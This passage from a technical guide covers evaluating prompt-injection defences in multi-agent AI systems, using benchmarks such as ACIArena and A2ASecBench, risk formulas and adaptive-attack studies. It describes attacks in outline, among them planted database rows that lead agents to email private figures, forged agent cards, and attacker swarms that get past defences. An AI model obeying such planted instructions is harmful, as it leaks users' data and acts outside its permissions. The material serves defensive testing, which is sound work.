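Models' outputs vary, so each combination needs several runs with the same settings.

A low attack success rate is evidence for a defence only if the attacks succeed without it. *GRAD* (2026) describes a test in which all 70 attacks reached an undefended agent but only one succeeded, so a defence tested on them would have had almost nothing to stop. When Safin and colleagues tested a deceived reviewer, no unsafe action occurred with the checks on or off, so the result was not evidence that the checks worked.

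For the third step, the team needs a list of stages and the evidence for each. The email leak could have these:

| How far the attack got | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It entered the system | The planted row is in the database agent's context |
| An agent obeyed it | The agent queried the private table without needing to |
| It reached the planner | The report asks for an email to an outside address |
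| It gained authority | The planner told the notification agent to send the numbers |
| It did harm | The mail log shows the numbers going out |
| It persisted | The address is still in a memory or ledger afterwards |

Suppose two versions of the assistant each leak once in 200 runs. In the first, attacks usually fail at the database agent. In the second, they usually reach the notification agent, where a single address check stops them. One configuration mistake could make the second version leak constantly, but the overall success rate would not show this. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) applies the same idea to long tasks, connecting evidence of the initial attack with its spread and verified consequences.

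Removing defences one at a time shows which of them stop attacks. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested an agent on 30 harmful scenarios with 12 attack texts each. One defence, which let risky tools run only after the platform had recorded a confirmation, stopped every attack when used alone. Another, which checked the details of each tool call, let 6.7 per cent of attacks through when used alone. If removing a defence changes nothing, another may be stopping the same attacks, so the team should test the system with both removed before dropping either.

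Researchers often don't compare a team of agents with a single agent. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 studied failures that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of those made the comparison. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a team, but not whether using a team made it worse.

Some failures, such as a rigged vote, have no single-agent version. Researchers can then keep the team and change one relation, for example by removing a link between two agents. Only 12 of the 36 evaluations that studied such failures did this. (Some evaluations studied both kinds.)

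### ACIArena and A2ASecBench

Two public benchmarks cover parts of this procedure. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how an attack on one agent spreads to others, which *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) calls agent cascading injection. ACIArena has 1,356 cases built from 28 attacks, which enter through an agent's inputs, its permanent instructions or the messages between agents. The attacks aim to hijack the system, disrupt its work or steal data. The benchmark runs them on six existing multi-agent systems, with one malicious agent at a time.

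It also measures how well attacks travel, using a weighted average of success rates:

```
PVI = Σ (Lᵢ / ΣLⱼ) × ASRᵢ
```

Here ASRᵢ is the attack success rate when agent i is malicious, and Lᵢ is the number of steps from that agent to the final answer. The index therefore gives more weight to attacks from agents further from the answer. If attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time from one step away and 40 per cent from three steps away, the index is (1 × 80 + 3 × 40) / 4, or 50 per cent.

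A low attack success rate can mean that the system works poorly. On medical questions, hijacking never succeeded against a system called CAMEL, but CAMEL answered only 7 per cent of the questions correctly when it was not under attack. AutoGen answered 67 per cent correctly when not under attack, and hijacking succeeded against it 47 per cent of the time.

Defences can also trade one problem for another. These are the results for MetaGPT on programming tasks:

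| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Hijacking | Disruption | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| Sandwich: repeat the user's task after the outside text | 51% | 10% | 0% | 72% |
| AGrail: an agent makes frequent safety checks | 7% | 12% | 97% | 20% |
| G-Safeguard: cut off suspicious agents | 31% | 46% | 93% | 43% |
| ACI-Sentinel: keep only what the task needs after each step | 44% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

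A team that tested the sandwich method only against hijacking and disruption would miss the increase in data theft. G-Safeguard did much worse here than in its developers' tests. An and colleagues attribute this to its design, which assumed identical agents that vote on an answer. Their own defence, ACI-Sentinel, raised the disruption rate from 60 to 74 per cent on another system, AgentVerse.

ACIArena uses mathematics, programming, science and medical tasks and judges the final response, so it cannot replace a test of the company assistant's email and database permissions. The models it tests are also old.

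Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, test weaknesses in how agents use the A2A protocol. Their system is based on the protocol's official sample code, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. The benchmark has six attacks:

- A forged card imitates a genuine agent's description.
- An agent hides abilities that its card does not list.
- An attacker opens many tasks and leaves them waiting for input until capacity runs out.
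- Agents pass work around in a circle.
- A link makes an agent fetch private data from its own network.
- A returned document contains code that could run in the user's browser.

Forged cards succeeded about 82 per cent of the time, and the other five attacks always succeeded. With a commercial guardrail in place, the last four attacks on the list still succeeded in 23 to 94 per cent of trials, depending on the attack and the setting.

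The success criteria affect how serious these figures are. In the forged-card test, the agent had to find one genuine card among ten forgeries. Choosing at random would fail 91 per cent of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance, and fewer forgeries would probably have produced a lower failure rate. The browser attack counted as successful when the returned document contained a test phrase, even if no code ran.

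### Why success rates cannot be ranked

Thirteen of the 44 evaluations in Yang and colleagues' audit calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different things. The same is true of studies that a team might compare when choosing a design:

| Study | What counts as an attempt | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues | One question to the assistant | The correct numbers reach the attacker's address |
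| An and colleagues | One task paired with one attack | The final response meets the attacker's goal |
| Li and colleagues | One trial of one protocol attack | Anything from choosing a forged card to a timeout |
| Paul and Nandy | One attack text on one route | An agent acts outside its role |
| Yin | One scenario with one attack text | A harmful tool call changes something |

A rate of 30 per cent in one row could be more alarming than 60 per cent in another. Even researchers who use the same benchmark can count differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores AgentDojo in two ways. The strict score requires the agent to achieve the attacker's exact goal, while the relaxed score also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. In one set of trials the strict rate was zero, but the logs showed that agents had often put off a payment because its details were incomplete, so an attacker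 who supplied them might have done better.

Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs both defences under the same conditions. Muruaga did this with Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of privileges. With the same model and tasks, both defences blocked every attack, and their scores for completing users' tasks under attack differed by less than two percentage points.

Yang and colleagues recommend stating whether a rate is per agent, per message or per run, and reporting usefulness separately. Many of the 44 evaluations also omitted basic details. Only 18 gave the exact number of agents, and 32 identified the models.

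### Paul and Nandy's before-and-after test

Paul and Nandy also tested four defences on their six-agent system: signed messages with a record of their origin, a filter at every agent's boundary, tools limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication. The starting system's only defence was warnings in the agents' instructions.

| Where the attack enters | Routes | Success before | Success with all four defences |
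|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The planner's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as published | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

The published final figure does not match the rest of the table. Weighting the "before" column by the number of routes gives the published 31.2 per cent, but the same calculation on the last column gives 3.2 per cent. With either final figure, the success rate of these attacks fell by more than 86 per cent.

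How well the defences would work elsewhere is much less certain. The attack texts were fixed, and the researchers had refined them to get past the original warnings but not the four defences. The rates are also the worst results from three older models.

The study tested the defences separately and all together, but never with just one missing, so it does not show whether a team could safely leave one out. It also did not compare the system with a single agent.

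Signed messages alone cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. This drop is hard to explain, because a deceived agent signs its own reports and a valid signature should not stop it from passing on a planted instruction. The record of each message's origin may have helped, but the study did not test it separately.

Paul and Nandy report that the defences add 225 milliseconds to a workflow, but they do not say how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. Their results support using several kinds of defence, but they do not show that 4 per cent is a realistic rate for another system.

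### From a success rate to a risk

A small chance of a leak on each query can add up to a large one. If an attack succeeds with probability p on every query exposed to it, the chance of at least one success in n queries is:

```
risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

Suppose an assistant leaks once in 500 exposed queries, the rate that Naik and colleagues measured for o4-mini on their smallest database. After 500 such queries the risk is:

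```
1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63
```

There is a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. The leak rate is uncertain because it is based on a single leak in 500 runs. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

A test with no successes also leaves some risk. Multi-CaMeL, for example, stopped all 949 attacks per model on MultiAgentDojo. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is the rate at which 949 failures in a row would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

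```
(1 − p)⁹⁴⁹ = 0.025
p ≈ 0.0039
1 − (1 − 0.0039)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86
```

The test therefore cannot rule out a true rate of about 0.4 per cent, which would mean an 86 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 exposures. This is a pessimistic limit, and the most likely rate could be zero. To lower the limit enough that the risk over 500 exposures falls below 5 per cent, a team would need about 36,000 trials without a success. For a severe harm, a design that makes the attack impossible is usually easier to justify than such a large test.

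Both calculations assume that every trial is independent and has the same chance of success, and that the test attacks resemble real ones. Benchmarks rarely meet the first condition. MultiAgentDojo's 949 cases reuse only 97 tasks. If all attacks on the same task succeeded or failed together, there would be only 97 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that the standard AgentDojo set also has 949 pairs, 560 of them in its office setting.

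Dependence can also make repeated attacks less successful than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The attacks probably succeeded quickly on some targets and almost never on others. Even so, the rate for one attempt greatly understated the risk from a persistent attacker.

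### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures resistance to texts written before the attacker saw the defence, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the difference this made for two defences that rely on the model's attention, the sandwich method and spotlighting (marking which text is trustworthy). AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. When the attacker searched for wording that worked, the success rate was more than 95 per cent against both defences.

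Current models resist prompt injection better than earlier ones, but a strong enough attacker still gets through. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents to attack a single agent in 100 scenarios. The attackers could see each result, share notes and make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, withstood 150 attempts in 87 per cent of scenarios but all 320 in only 66 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 34 to 10 per cent, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash withstood all 320 attempts in just 1 per cent of scenarios.

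The result also depended on the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon withstood every scenario for 150 attempts, so a team that tested only with this weaker attacker would have recorded a perfect score.

These figures do not directly measure real harm. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' outside protections, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions such as logging a false heart rate, which a model has less reason to refuse. Real attackers may also get fewer attempts and less feedback.

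Checks outside the model have done better in adaptive tests, although there have been fewer such tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that evolved its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked replies before the user saw them, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

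Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in a similar way. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. But they used one small model and one handwritten attack template, and warn that a stronger attack might still work.

A team that cannot build an adaptive attacker can assume that persuasion succeeds. It can insert the attacker's tool call directly, as Muruaga did, or make the sub-agents obey planted instructions, as Zhou and colleagues did. This tests the outside checks without depending on anyone's skill at writing attacks, but the team still needs separate tests of whether the planner would believe a false figure.

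### Acceptance criteria

A system can do well on security tests and still be useless. Yin tested two pairs of defences. The first combined the confirmation requirement with the checks on tool details, and the second combined stern instructions with a keyword filter. No attack succeeded against either pair, but the first allowed all 20 legitimate tasks and the second allowed none.

A team should therefore set its criteria before testing and require the system to meet all of them. For the company assistant they might look like this, with thresholds that are only examples:

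| Criterion | Test | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Make every agent obey planted text on every mapped path | No private number leaves the table and no unauthorised email goes out |
| False answers | Make the database agent report wrong figures | The manager sees a warning whenever the outside check disagrees |
| Usefulness | Run each type of ordinary request with the defences on and off | No type loses more than five percentage points |
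| False blocking | Run legitimate requests that look risky | At most one in 100 wrongly refused |
| Recovery | Plant an instruction, let it spread, then repair and restart the system | No copy remains, and repeating the original question causes no private query |

Usefulness needs a separate threshold for each type of request because an average can hide a large loss in one of them. When Muruaga's gateway refused every action that needed approval, completed tasks fell by 4.0 percentage points in AgentDojo's travel setting and by 18.8 in banking. Simulated approval eliminated the loss in travel but left a loss of 10.0 points in banking.

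Testers should measure false blocking per request, since a small error rate per message adds up over a workflow with many messages. Paul and Nandy's boundary filter wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless content. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in their workflow, about 29 per cent of harmless requests would trigger at least one false alarm.

Models, instructions and permissions change often, so a system that passed last month may fail now. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running security tests automatically before each release. It suggests, for example, rejecting a version if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points on any route. That threshold may be reasonable for minor harms, but it is ten times the one-in-500 leak rate in the calculation above. A single confirmed leak from the private table should stop the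 release.
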